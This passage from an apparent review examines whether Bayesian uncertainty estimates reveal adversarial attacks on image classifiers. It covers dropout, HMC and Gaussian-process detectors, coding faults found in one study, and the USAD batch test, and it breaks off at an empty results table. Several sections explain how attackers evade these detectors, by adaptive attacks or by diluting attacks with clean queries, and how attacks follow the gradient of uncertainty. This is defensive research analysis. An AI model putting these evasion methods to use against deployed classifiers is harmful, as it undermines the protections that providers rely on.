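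The transformed copies rule out the trivial solution of a network that assigns high uncertainty to everything except its exact training images. Such a network makes no confident errors but is useless. The network can cover new images only through the transformations built into its architecture.

The main difficulty is the condition on mutual information, which assumes that uncertainty is high wherever the network might go wrong. Gal and Smith say that theirs is not an existence proof. They add that uncertainty has to grow fast enough with distance from the data, and that in some Gaussian processes it does not. Defenders can learn from the theorem which property to look for, but it gives no reason to think that a particular network has it.

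To see how close a real network could come to meeting the theorem's conditions, Gal and Smith used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), a sampling method whose draws approach the exact posterior if it runs for long enough. HMC takes too much computation for large networks. On the synthetic digits, its mutual information was high where the image density was low, as the theorem requires. At ε = 0.1, the momentum attack changed only 14% of labels, compared with 10% for random noise. At ε = 0.2, the attack changed 32% and noise changed 23%.

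That attack was probably too weak to show whether near-exact Bayesian networks are resistant, because it drew a single new network for each gradient. In *Attacking Bayes*, Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024) averaged the predictions of 10 sampled networks at every step and ran PGD for 40 steps. On MNIST, with ε = 0.3, this cut the accuracy of an HMC network from 99.3% to 0.6%. The two results don't directly contradict each other, because the later test used a larger budget and real digits, but the apparent resistance of near-exact Bayesian networks disappeared in that harder test.

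### One-step attacks on approximate Bayesian networks

The early experiments with approximations that needed less computation were encouraging. Li and Gal attacked fully connected networks on MNIST and computed predictive entropy from 10 dropout samples. In a one-step attack, the entropy of the dropout networks kept rising as the step grew, while an ordinary network confidently mislabelled digits that were still easy to read.

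A targeted attack then pushed other digits towards the class 0 in steps of 0.01. After 40 steps the dropout networks were still fairly unsure. By the time they became confident, the images looked like zeros to a person as well. An image that looks like a zero is hardly an adversarial example, so this result favours the dropout networks. But the uncertainty measure was predictive entropy, so the result doesn't show that the models disagreed.

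In *Adversarial Phenomenon in the Eyes of Bayesian Deep Learning*, Rawat, Wistuba and Nicolae (2017) compared four kinds of Bayesian network on MNIST, with 100 samples each, using three measures: predictive entropy, mutual information and the variation ratio (the share of samples that do not predict the most common class). All three rose with the strength of the attack. They also rose when the attacker had computed the perturbation on a separate, ordinary network.

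Rawat and colleagues used only FGSM, though, and found that uncertainty behaved much the same under Gaussian noise. They take this as a sign that the networks treat adversarial images as lying away from the data. A detector could use this rise in uncertainty to flag attacks, but it would also flag noisy photographs.

### Confident predictions on nonsense images

If dropout reproduced the exact posterior, its uncertainty would be high on every image unlike the training data. Smith and Gal tested this by compressing MNIST to two numbers per image, decoding points from across the resulting plane, and measuring a dropout network's uncertainty on each decoded image. The measures worked well near the training digits. Further out, they found what they call holes, regions where the network made confident predictions for meaningless shapes, including one it labelled a 2.

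Gal and Smith repeated the comparison using HMC, which did not have these holes. At some points, dropout's mutual information was zero while HMC's was well above zero. The likely reason is how dropout approximates the posterior. As Li and Gal explain, its training objective penalises the approximation for including weights that the posterior rules out, but not for leaving out weights that the posterior allows. The sampled networks may then all extrapolate in the same way.

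An attacker doesn't need gradients to find regions far from the training data where the network is confident. Gal and Smith laid a grid over the latent plane, measured the network's uncertainty at each point, and decoded the confident points furthest from any training digit. This method produced nonsense images with a predicted probability above 0.9 in 76% of attempts, compared with 60% for a one-step gradient attack, though they generated only 15 images.

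Combining several dropout networks trained from different starting weights removed some of the regions where a single network is confident but wrong. On MNIST, an ensemble of four reduced the success rate of the momentum attack from 37% to 26% at ε = 0.1, but at ε = 0.175 the attack still succeeded 79% of the time, down from 91%.

### Cats against dogs

Smith and Gal first tested, on unattacked images, whether mutual information stays low when an image is merely ambiguous. They took 3,000 pairs of MNIST digits from different classes and made images halfway between the two digits in each pair. Averaging the pixels superimposes the two digits, giving an image unlike anything in the training set, while averaging the autoencoder's codes gives a plausible digit that could belong to either class. Entropy was high for both kinds of image, but mutual information was high mainly for the superimposed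 digits.

Their main experiment used photographs of cats and dogs. They took a ResNet, a widely used image classifier, that had been trained on ImageNet, and replaced its last layer with a dropout layer and a new two-class output. At test time they ran 20 passes with dropout on. Only the end of the network was random, so the 20 sampled models shared all the earlier layers. An attack that changed the features in those layers therefore changed the input to the dropout layer in every model.

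The attacks were BIM, the momentum attack and a one-step gradient attack, with budgets of 5 and 10 on the 0–255 pixel scale. The negatives were clean photographs and photographs with Gaussian noise. The table gives the AUC of each score as a detector.

| Attack | Labels changed (dropout network) | Entropy, no dropout | Predictive entropy, dropout | Mutual information, dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
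| BIM, ε = 5 | 90% | 0.32 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| Momentum, ε = 5 | 92% | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.66 |
| One step, ε = 5 | 56% | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.56 |
| BIM, ε = 10 | 92% | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.71 |
| Momentum, ε = 10 | 91% | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.66 |
| One step, ε = 10 | 55% | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.53 |

Entropy was informative even with an AUC of 0.07, because the adversarial image had lower entropy than the negative in 93% of pairs. This matches the far end of the logistic path, where entropy is also low. CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, also has lower entropy under attack.

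A detector that instead flagged low entropy would have an AUC of 0.93 on the same images. But it would flag the clearest clean photographs first and do no better than chance against the one-step attack. It would probably also miss attacks that stop at the boundary, where entropy is high. To choose between the two rules, a defender would have to know in advance how far the attacker intended to push the input.

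Mutual information was the only score that changed in the right direction throughout, but its results were modest. When Smith and Gal counted only the images whose label had changed, its AUC against the one-step attack was 0.50 at ε = 5 and 0.49 at ε = 10, which is no better than guessing. On MNIST, by contrast, one-step attacks had reliably raised uncertainty.

### Errors in the cats-and-dogs experiment

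Feng and colleagues examined the code behind these figures and found three faults.

The program mistakenly clipped the noisy photographs' pixel values to the range from 0 to 1, although they were on a scale of 0 to 255. This erased most of the content and made the images look nearly alike. The network's mutual information on them was very small, so they were easy negatives. If they made up half the negatives and always scored below the adversarial images, and the clean photographs were indistinguishable from the adversarial images, the AUC would be 0.75. That is slightly above the best figure in the table, 0.73, so a score that high doesn't require any ability to tell adversarial images from clean photographs. The faulty negatives can't be the whole explanation, however, because similar negatives gave only 0.56 against the one-step attack.

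The program also misapplied batch normalisation, which rescales the activations inside a network using averages. These averages should be fixed at test time, but the program recomputed them from each batch. Because it ran clean, noisy and adversarial images in separate batches, the scores could reflect which group an image came from.

Finally, the attack software applied the softmax function to outputs that were already probabilities. With two classes, this turns a probability of 0.99 into 0.73. Feng and colleagues say that the extra softmax weakened the attack.

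After they corrected the faults, detection was no better than random, and mutual information had no advantage over predictive entropy. They measured accuracy after rejecting the most uncertain inputs, not AUC, so the AUC of 0.73 has no corrected equivalent. Still, the experiment no longer supports the claim that epistemic uncertainty reveals attacks on realistic photographs.

The correction may also apply to Gal and Smith's test of another network, VGG13, on cats and dogs, which followed the same set-up. In that test, an ensemble of five dropout networks raised the AUC of mutual information from 0.63 to 0.77. Feng and colleagues did not re-examine this result, but it needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

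### A landmine classifier whose uncertainty rose

In *Uncertainty Quantification in Surface Landmines and UXO Classification Using MC Dropout*, Lekhak, Ientilucci and colleagues (2025) report a clear rise in uncertainty under attack. They trained a ResNet-50 on simulated images of grenades, landmines, projectiles and rockets, and measured the variance of its output over 100 dropout passes. The variance was 0.222 for a clean image and between 0.278 and 0.555 after FGSM, and it reached 2.454 and 5.614 after PGD.

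These results come from one clean image and five altered copies of it. Lekhak and colleagues call the work a proof of concept and acknowledge that other attacks might not produce the same trend.

The size of the numbers also raises a question about what they measure. The variance of a probability can't exceed 0.25, and even the sum over four classes can't exceed 0.75. The larger figures must therefore come from something else, most likely the raw scores before softmax. The network has a single dropout layer, just before the output. If dropout switches off each unit with probability $r$ and rescales the rest to compensate, the variance of a raw score is

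$$\mathrm{Var} = \frac{r}{1-r}\sum_j (w_j h_j)^2$$

where $h_j$ is the activation of unit $j$ and $w_j$ its weight. Doubling every activation quadruples this variance, but it also widens the gaps between the scores and so tends to make the predicted probabilities more extreme. A rising variance of the raw scores could thus accompany a more confident error. It is possible that PGD produced the largest values because it pushed the image furthest past the boundary.

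### The same networks under one step and forty

The best test of the argument is to change only the attack and keep the networks fixed. Feng and colleagues ran this test with HMC, MC dropout, Bayes by Backprop and function-space variational inference, a newer method that defines its training objective over the functions a network computes rather than its weights. They mixed equal numbers of clean and attacked images, rejected those with the highest predictive entropy first, and averaged the accuracy on the remaining images over rejection rates from 0 to 99%. If the network classifies every clean image correctly and every attacked one wrongly, a perfect detector scores 87.5, random rejection scores 50, and a detector that rejects all the clean images first scores 12.5.

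| Data and attack | HMC | MC dropout | Bayes by Backprop | Function-space |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, FGSM | 86.7 | 83.3 | 75.0 | 88.5 |
| MNIST, PGD | 63.2 | 24.6 | 35.3 | 38.8 |
| FashionMNIST, FGSM | 76.2 | 75.3 | 62.0 | 69.6 |
| FashionMNIST, PGD | 47.7 | 31.9 | 30.7 | 30.9 |
| CIFAR-10, FGSM | – | 77.0 | 82.4 | 85.2 |
| CIFAR-10, PGD | – | 22.9 | 19.8 | 20.8 |

Under FGSM, every method did better than random rejection, in line with the early MNIST studies. The attack's weakness partly explains this, since the HMC network still classified 21% of the attacked MNIST digits correctly. Under PGD, every approximate method scored well below 50, so these methods tended to be more certain about the attacked images than the clean ones. This version of PGD aimed only to cause errors. Attackers who also try to reduce uncertainty can usually lower the scores further.

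HMC is the exception, but only on MNIST. Under PGD, the HMC network made almost no correct predictions, yet entropy still ranked attacked digits above clean ones more often than not, with a score of 63.2. A closer approximation to the posterior may therefore preserve some of the signal that dropout loses. On FashionMNIST, a similar collection of clothing images, HMC did no better than random rejection. Feng and colleagues could run HMC only on a network with about 100,000 parameters, so nobody knows whether near-exact inference would do better on a large one.

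## Detectors built on uncertainty

Researchers were building detectors from uncertainty scores by 2017. Seven years later, Feng and colleagues showed that a longer attack can leave approximate Bayesian networks more certain of attacked images than of clean ones, but early results had already shown this problem. Most designs since those early results try to get around it by adding something to the score, such as a second measurement, a different training method, or a larger group of inputs tested together.

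### Dropout variance and feature density

Feinman and colleagues ran each image through a network 50 times with dropout on and computed the softmax variance. A threshold on this variance is the simplest kind of detector.

They added a score for how closely the image resembles training images of the class that the network predicts. They measured resemblance with the activations of the last hidden layer, $\phi(x)$, because classes are easier to separate there than in pixels. If $X_t$ is the set of training images of the predicted class $t$, the density score is

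$$\hat K(x) = \sum_{x_i \in X_t} \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|\phi(x)-\phi(x_i)\|^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

A training image with similar activations adds almost 1 to the sum and a distant one adds almost nothing, so a low total is suspicious. The width σ needs tuning because the density drops to zero between training images if σ is too small and hardly varies if σ is too large.

The two scores should catch different attacks. An image just past the decision boundary may resemble the wrong class, but its predictions are likely to vary across dropout runs. An image pushed further may get the same prediction on every run but still lie away from real members of the class. Feinman and colleagues acknowledge that an image both close to the wrong class's data and far from the boundary would be hard to detect.

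They tested five attacks on networks for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. One attack, the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), changes a few pixels by large amounts. The table shows how often each attack moved the two scores in the expected direction on CIFAR-10, and the AUC of a logistic classifier that combines the two scores. The negative examples were clean and noisy images.

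| Attack | Variance rose, CIFAR-10 | Density fell, CIFAR-10 | Combined AUC, CIFAR-10 | Combined AUC, MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 74.7% | 70.1% | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| BIM-A | 83.4% | 76.4% | 0.81 | 0.97 |
| BIM-B | 4.0% | 98.8% | 0.95 | 0.82 |
| JSMA | 93.5% | 91.5% | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Carlini-Wagner ($L_0$) | 92.9% | 92.4% | 0.92 | 0.98 |

BIM-A usually raised the variance, but BIM-B, which continues past the decision boundary, raised it in only 4% of images. A threshold on variance alone would therefore have missed nearly all BIM-B images. The density score made up for this, and combining the two scores gave an AUC over all attacks of 0.93 on MNIST, 0.90 on SVHN and 0.86 on CIFAR-10.

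Feinman and colleagues describe the method as oblivious to the attack algorithm. This is true of the two scores but not of the logistic classifier, which learned how to weight the scores from adversarial examples made with the same attacks. High variance is evidence of BIM-A and low variance is evidence of BIM-B, so the best weights depend on which attacks the defender expects. None of the attackers in these tests knew about the detector. Later in 2017, Carlini and Wagner defeated it with attacks designed to take it into account.

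### A Gaussian process with a range of normal values

Dropout only approximates Bayesian inference, so a detector might do better with a model built so that its uncertainty grows with distance from the data. Grosse, Pfaff and colleagues (2017), in *How Wrong Am I?*, tested Gaussian process classifiers on two-class problems. For each input, the model computes the mean and variance of a score and converts them into a class probability. With their kernel, the variance is low near training inputs, and they expected it to rise under attack.

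Their rule takes the range that holds 95% of the variances of clean test inputs and rejects any input whose variance falls outside it. They apply the same rule to the size of the mean. Because the rule rejects unusually low values as well as high ones, it can in principle catch attacks that make the model too certain.

The data were spam emails, PDF files that might contain malware, and two pairs of MNIST digits. Some attackers had full access to the Gaussian process, and others attacked an ordinary network and transferred the results. All of them tried to fool the classifier without accounting for the rejection rule. The table shows transferred attacks, including inputs that failed to fool the classifier, so a low rejection rate matters only where the classifier mislabeled many inputs.

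| Data | Clean inputs rejected | FGSM, ε = 0.4: rejected | FGSM: still classified correctly | Carlini-Wagner ($L_2$): rejected | Carlini-Wagner: still classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 8.1% | 100% | 5.6% | 0% | 71.6% |
| MNIST, 1 or 9 | 8.9% | 100% | 40.7% | 0.2% | 99.8% |
| MNIST, 3 or 8 | 0.4% | 0% | 49.1% | 0% | 54.4% |
| PDF malware | 11.0% | 0% | 95.0% | – | – |

The rule worked on large one-step changes to spam and to the digits 1 and 9. On the digits 3 and 8, about half the attacked images fooled the classifier and the rule rejected none of them. This is probably because predictions for clean 3s and 8s were already so uncertain that an attack could add little more uncertainty. The mean scores for these clean images had an average magnitude of about 0.00000001, which puts nearly every prediction close to 50%.

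The Carlini-Wagner attack evaded detection almost completely, and more than a quarter of its spam emails fooled the classifier. Grosse and colleagues suggest that the kernel may be the reason. It measures similarity by $L_2$ distance, which this attack keeps small, so the altered inputs still look close to the training data. They left other kernels, and attackers who know the detection rule, to later work.

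### Four uncertainty scores and a second classifier

In *Closeness and Uncertainty Aware Adversarial Examples Detection in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Tuna, Catak and Eskil (2021) focus mainly on the reversal under longer attacks. They attacked one image with increasing budgets and saw uncertainty rise and then fall. They concluded that a detector needs another score for attacks that go past the peak in uncertainty.

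The detector takes 50 dropout passes and computes four uncertainty scores. The first is softmax variance, which the paper calls epistemic uncertainty. The second, aleatoric uncertainty, is the average of $p(1-p)$ over the passes and classes. The third is the epistemic score divided by the aleatoric score, which the paper calls scibilic uncertainty, and the fourth is predictive entropy.

The fifth score, closeness, comes from a small second network. Tuna and colleagues passed clean training images, noisy copies and copies attacked with BIM through the main network to get the activations of its last hidden layer. They trained the small network to predict the true class from these activations, even when the main network misclassified the image. At test time, the closeness score is the probability that the small network gives to the main network's prediction. If the main network labels an attacked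 image of a dog "truck" but the small network gives "truck" a probability of 0.02, the image is suspicious.

A logistic classifier combines the five scores. The table gives AUCs against clean and noisy images.

| Data and attack | ε | Variance | Entropy | Closeness | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, BIM | 0.12 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0.96 |
| MNIST, BIM | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
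| FashionMNIST, BIM | 0.03 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| FashionMNIST, BIM | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| CIFAR-10, BIM | 0.04 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| CIFAR-10, DeepFool | 0.04 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.96 |
| CIFAR-10, FGSM | 0.04 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.72 |

On MNIST, variance became a much worse detector as the attack budget grew, while closeness improved. Closeness did worse at small budgets because the attack often failed, so both networks gave the same correct answer. The ratio score was the least reliable, with an AUC of 0.33 against BIM on FashionMNIST at the larger budget. FGSM attacks on CIFAR-10 remained hard to detect even with all five scores.

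The small network had seen BIM images during training, and PGD images closely resemble them, which may have helped the closeness score against both attacks. The full detector also did well against Carlini-Wagner attacks, which the small network had not seen, with AUCs between 0.91 and 1.00. Tuna and colleagues ran every attack with a software package's default settings and assumed the attacker did not know about the detector. An attacker who did know would have to fool both the small network and the main one, which are ordinary differentiable networks.

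Aldahdooh and colleagues (2021) built a detector, SFAD, without training it on attacks. SFAD adds classifiers that take the outputs of the main network's last layers as input, and each has an extra output trained to signal when to abstain. SFAD flags an input if these classifiers abstain, have low confidence or disagree with the main network. In tests against high-confidence Carlini-Wagner attacks, which don't require the attacker to know the detector, SFAD resisted the attacks on MNIST but only partly on CIFAR-10.

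### Networks trained to be unsure

A defender can also train the main network to output high uncertainty on altered inputs. Malinin and Gales did this in 2019 with prior networks, which output a distribution over class probabilities in a single pass. In a two-class problem, two positive numbers define this distribution. The pair (100, 100) means the probability of each class is almost certainly near one half, while (1, 1) means every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The average prediction is (0.5, 0.5) in both cases, but the mutual information is 0.002 nats for the first pair and 0.19 for the second.

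Malinin and Gales trained a network to give a wide distribution to images they attacked during training. They also tested attackers who knew of the detector and tried to change the label without raising the uncertainty. These attacks could still succeed, but they took more computation than attacks on MC dropout or on networks given standard adversarial training, which teaches the correct labels of attacked images.

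LiBRe, by Deng, Yang and colleagues (2021), takes less compute to train. It starts from a trained network, makes only the last few layers Bayesian and fine-tunes the result. During fine-tuning, it adds random noise to images instead of crafting attacks, and trains the sampled networks to produce different features for the noisy images. Noise takes much less compute to generate than attacks, but the approach relies on this variation carrying over to adversarial examples. The detection score is the variance of the features across the sampled networks. Deng and colleagues tested LiBRe mainly against attacks aimed at the classifier alone.

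### USAD tests a batch of queries

All these detectors judge one input at a time. *USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) instead tests whether a batch of recent queries differs from a reference set of clean inputs. A provider could queue queries and run the test whenever enough have arrived. If the test rejects the batch, the provider knows that something has changed but not which queries are responsible.

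Earlier batch tests mostly used the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares the average positions of two sets of features. Zhou and colleagues found that the MMD values of clean and adversarial batches overlapped heavily even when their features differed greatly in spread. USAD therefore uses two statistics that are sensitive to spread.

Variance discrepancy (VD) compares how widely the features of the two sets are scattered. The features $f(z)$ are the activations of the network's next-to-last layer, and a Gaussian kernel makes the similarity of two inputs 1 if their features are identical and close to 0 if they are far apart. The spread of a set $Z$ is one minus the average similarity of its pairs:

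$$\hat V(Z) = 1 - \underset{i\neq j}{\mathrm{mean}}\; \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|f(z_i)-f(z_j)\|^2}{b^2}\right), \qquad \mathrm{VD} = \big(\hat V(X)-\hat V(Y)\big)^2$$

Here $X$ is the reference set, $Y$ the batch of queries and $b$ the width of the kernel. If pairs of clean images have an average similarity of 0.6 and pairs of queries 0.3, the spreads are 0.4 and 0.7, and VD is 0.09. VD is also 0.09 if the queries bunch, with an average similarity of 0.9. The detector therefore works without advance knowledge of whether an attack will scatter the features or bunch them.

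Zhou and colleagues call this global uncertainty, but VD has no value for a single input, so it is not predictive uncertainty in the usual sense.

Perturbation-based covariance discrepancy (PCD) is closer to the usual meaning. For each image, the defender makes 200 copies with Gaussian noise whose standard deviation is 1/255 of the pixel range, and extracts the features of each copy. The covariance matrix of these features, $\Sigma_x$, records how much they move and in which directions. PCD then applies MMD to the matrices, with a kernel ρ that measures the similarity of two matrices:

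$$\mathrm{PCD} = \underset{i\neq j}{\mathrm{mean}}\;\rho(\Sigma_{x_i},\Sigma_{x_j}) + \underset{i\neq j}{\mathrm{mean}}\;\rho(\Sigma_{y_i},\Sigma_{y_j}) - 2\,\underset{i,j}{\mathrm{mean}}\;\rho(\Sigma_{x_i},\Sigma_{y_j})$$

This value is about zero if the two sets react to noise in the same way, and it grows if the queries are either less or more stable than clean images. Covering both cases matters because Yu and colleagues found that attackers can push an image so deep into the wrong class that noise hardly affects it.

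USAD combines the two statistics in a vector $t = (\mathrm{VD}, \mathrm{PCD})$ and computes $t^\top\hat\Sigma^{-1}t$, where $\hat\Sigma$ is the estimated covariance matrix of the two statistics when both sets are clean. Multiplying by its inverse puts the statistics on a common scale and reduces double counting when they are correlated.

### The permutation test

To set the threshold, the defender repeatedly shuffles the reference images and queries together, splits them into two groups of the original sizes and recomputes the statistic. If the queries are clean, the real split's statistic should be equally likely to take any rank among the shuffled ones. Zhou and colleagues used 100 shuffles and a significance level of 5%, so USAD rejects the batch only if at most four shuffled splits score at least as high as the real one. When the queries are clean, this happens with probability at most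 5/101.

This guarantee needs no assumption about the attack, but it requires clean queries to come from the same distribution as the reference set. It also applies to each test separately, so a provider that splits 10,000 clean queries into 200 batches of 50 should expect up to 10 false alarms.

### Test power by budget and batch size

Test power is the share of adversarial batches that a test rejects. The main experiments used a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, and every query in a batch was an adversarial example that fooled this model. The table shows the power against AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, with 50 queries. SAMMD, an earlier test, applies MMD to the same kind of features.

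| ε | SAMMD | PCD | VD | USAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| 2/255 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3/255 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4/255 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Zhou and colleagues report near-perfect detection of all five attacks they tried when ε was at least 4/255, but at 1/255 USAD missed 70% of the batches. Their iterative attacks also took only five steps, each one fifth of the budget, whereas Feng and colleagues used 40.

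These attackers did not know about the detector. In a further test, attackers had full access to the classifier and the detector, and used PGD to raise the classification loss while lowering the detection statistic. The next table compares ordinary PGD with this adaptive attack at ε = 4/255. Each adaptive column shows a separate attack on the named statistic.

| Batch size | VD, ordinary | VD, adaptive | PCD, ordinary | PCD, adaptive | USAD, ordinary | USAD, adaptive |
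|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.19 | 0.49 | 0.39 | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.83 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 30 | 1.00 | 0.42 | 0.96 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 50 | 1.00 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Adding PCD to VD brings no benefit against ordinary PGD. When the attacker targets VD, VD's power at 10 queries falls from 1.00 to 0.19. PCD loses less power, probably because an attacker can adjust how features are scattered more easily than how each image reacts to noise. USAD retains more power than either, possibly because changes that hide one statistic tend to expose the other.

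Another possible explanation is that the attack was too weak. Its objective subtracts the statistic from the total classification loss but has no constant to balance the two, whereas Carlini and Wagner's attack searches for such a constant. The combined statistic may also be harder to minimise by gradient descent. A better attack could only lower the power, so USAD's power against an attacker who knows it and sends 10 queries is at most 0.82.

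Zhou and colleagues also prove that the test's power approaches 1 as batches grow, assuming that attacked inputs differ from clean ones in spread or in their reaction to noise. An attacker whose inputs matched clean ones in both respects would evade the test, however many queries the defender collected.

### Diluted attacks and harmless changes

An attacker can also avoid detection by sending adversarial examples slowly enough that most of each batch is clean. Zhou and colleagues measured this with ordinary PGD and batches of 50.

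| Clean share of the batch | SAMMD | VD | USAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 40% | 0.34 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 60% | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 80% | 0.05 | 0.78 | 0.35 |
| 100% | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.04 |

USAD always flagged a batch of ten adversarial images, but it flagged a batch of ten adversarial and 40 clean images only 35% of the time. VD alone did better, so what USAD adds to VD to protect against adaptive attackers makes it weaker against diluted attacks. If only one query in a thousand is adversarial, most batches of 50 contain no adversarial queries and the rest usually contain one. USAD would probably reject batches with one adversarial query little more often than clean batches. It suits a provider worried about a burst of attacks, but a single well-chosen input is likely to get through.

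Harmless changes can also trigger USAD, because it tests only whether queries differ from the reference set. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary shifts in the data may alter the same statistics that attacks do. For instance, if most users suddenly upload photographs of dogs, the features will cluster and VD will rise. In the harmless shift they examined, the values of VD and PCD still separated the shifted batches from adversarial ones. But the provider would need a further rule to make that distinction, as well as a reference set updated to reflect normal use.

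Zhou and colleagues suggest using a detector for single inputs once USAD has rejected a batch. They also split each statistic into contributions from individual queries. These contributions can be used to rank the most suspicious queries, but the false-alarm guarantee doesn't cover that ranking.

### What the detectors share and what they cost to run

All these detectors need access to the model's internals or to repeated random runs, so a customer who receives only labels can't use them. They also compare each input with the model's behavior on clean or training data, so they need recalibrating when that data changes. They differ more in how much computation they need. The table covers the four detectors with the most clearly described procedures and treats VD separately, since a provider could run it alone.

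| Detector | Computation for each query | What the defender stores |
|---|---|---|
| Feinman and colleagues | 50 dropout passes and a comparison with every training image of the predicted class | Activations of the training images |
| Grosse and colleagues | A comparison with every training input, plus matrix arithmetic for the variance | The training inputs and a matrix whose size grows with their number squared |
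| Tuna and colleagues | 50 dropout passes and one pass through the small network | The small network |
| VD alone | One pass and comparisons within the batch | Features of the reference images |
| USAD | 201 passes and comparisons of covariance matrices | Features and covariance matrices of the reference images |

Some dropout detectors need less computation than their number of passes suggests. Feinman and colleagues placed dropout only near the end of their networks, so a defender could run the computationally heavy early layers once and repeat only the last few. USAD adds noise to the pixels, so every copy has to go through nearly the whole network. PCD needs about 10,000 passes for a batch of 50 queries, although these can run in parallel. The 100 shuffles take little computation by comparison because they reuse similarities the defender has already computed.

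USAD also has to wait for a batch to fill. If the provider answers queries as they arrive, the attacker may already have the result of a successful attack by the time the test runs.

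## Attacks that follow uncertainty to cause errors

Tuna and colleagues described an attack that follows the gradient of softmax variance to find errors in a 2021 preprint and a 2022 journal article. Other researchers have used uncertainty to build a single perturbation that works on many images and to attack networks whose weights they can't see.

### Following the gradient of the variance

Each step of the attack goes as follows:

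1. Run the current image through the network 50 times with dropout on, and compute the softmax variance $U$ of the predictions.
2. Compute the gradient of $U$ with respect to every pixel.
3. Move every pixel by α in the direction that raises $U$, and clip the result to the perturbation budget.

As a formula, this is BIM with $U$ in place of the loss:

$$x'_{i+1} = \mathrm{clip}_{x,\epsilon}\big(x'_i + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x U(x'_i))\big)$$

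Like BIM-A, the basic version stops as soon as the label changes. A one-step version corresponds to FGSM. The gradient doesn't depend on the true class, because $U$ measures only how much the runs vary.

A second version, which corresponds to BIM-B, continues after the label changes but reverses the sign of the step to reduce the variance. If it works, the network makes the same error with less variance. The published algorithm never reverses the sign again, even if reducing the variance returns the image to its original class.

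The hybrid attack adds an ordinary loss step to the variance step and stops at the first change of label:

$$x'_{i+1} = \mathrm{clip}_{x,\epsilon}\big(x'_i + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x U(x'_i)) + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x'_i, y))\big)$$

Dropout is on for the first gradient and off for the second.

### Why higher uncertainty can lead to an error

Raising a model's uncertainty doesn't necessarily cause an error. In a two-class logistic model, entropy peaks at the decision boundary, so an attacker who raised it in small steps would stop there. Tuna and colleagues argue that softmax variance can peak beyond the boundary, in which case raising it to that peak moves the image into the wrong class.

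A small calculation shows when this happens. Suppose the sampled models give an image scores with mean $z$ and a small standard deviation $s$, and let $p$ be the probability of the true class at the mean score. The variance of that probability is then roughly

$$\mathrm{Var}[p] \approx \big(p(1-p)\big)^2 s^2$$

The first factor is largest at the boundary, so the variance also peaks there if $s$ is constant. If $s$ grows by 22% for each unit that the score falls, the peak moves past the boundary, to where the true class has probability 0.4. If $s$ shrinks by 18% per unit, the peak is at 0.6, and the attack may stall there while the prediction is still correct.

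Tuna and colleagues expect the variance to increase with distance from the training data. They illustrate this with a ten-neuron network fitted to a straight line, where the variance and the error were high in regions without training points. Dropout networks don't always behave this way on images, as Smith and Gal showed with nonsense digits that such networks classified confidently.

Step size also helps the attacker, because signed gradient steps don't shrink near a peak in uncertainty. The image can therefore overshoot a peak that lies on the decision boundary and be misclassified. The basic version of the attack stops at the first error, so it only needs to overshoot once.

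The second version gives some evidence of where the peak usually lies. If an image has crossed the boundary but not yet reached the peak, lowering the variance tends to push it back into its original class. In the preprint, the second version had 14% fewer successes than the first on MNIST, 15% fewer on FashionMNIST and 5% fewer on CIFAR-10. This suggests that most images had passed the peak by the time their label changed, or were at least where lowering the variance moved them further into the wrong class. The share that had not passed the peak could be higher than these figures suggest, because an image that crosses the boundary on one of the last steps has few steps left in which to return.

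### The loss around two digits

To compare the two gradients, Tuna and colleagues plotted the loss around a handwritten 7. They first moved the image in the direction of the loss gradient and in a random direction, and the highest loss was 3.783. When they replaced the loss gradient with the variance gradient, the highest loss was 3.713. When they combined the loss and variance directions, it was 4.167. In all three plots, the network's label changed from 7 to 2.

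These differences are small once converted to probabilities. The true class had a probability of 2.3% at the first maximum, 2.4% at the second and 1.6% at the third. The third plot also had an advantage because it combined two useful directions, while the others each paired a useful direction with a random one.

The two gradients had the same sign at 693 of the image's 784 pixels, or 88%. One would expect close agreement for a correctly classified image, because loss and uncertainty both tend to rise as the image moves toward the decision boundary.

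On a second digit, the highest loss was 0.285 in the loss direction, 0.811 in the variance direction and 0.845 with both. The variance direction produced an error, but the loss direction never did. The signs agreed at only 639 pixels (82%). So the variance gradient can find an error that a single loss direction misses, but two digits are too few to tell how common such images are.

Tuna and colleagues explain the benefit by saying that a trained network only approximates the best possible predictor, and that epistemic uncertainty helps correct for this. This explanation is doubtful, because the variance comes from the same trained network as the loss and contains no outside information about the right answer. A more modest explanation is that gradient ascent on the loss can get stuck, and a second direction that mostly agrees with the first helps it continue.

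### Success rates in the preprint and the article

In the main experiments, the attacks changed only images that the network had classified correctly. The budget ε was 0.15 for MNIST, 0.05 for FashionMNIST and 0.2/255 for CIFAR-10. The iterative attacks took ten steps of 0.2ε on the first two datasets and five steps of 0.3ε on CIFAR-10. Each cell gives the percentage of images whose predicted label changed, with the preprint's figure first and the article's second.

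| Attack | MNIST | FashionMNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
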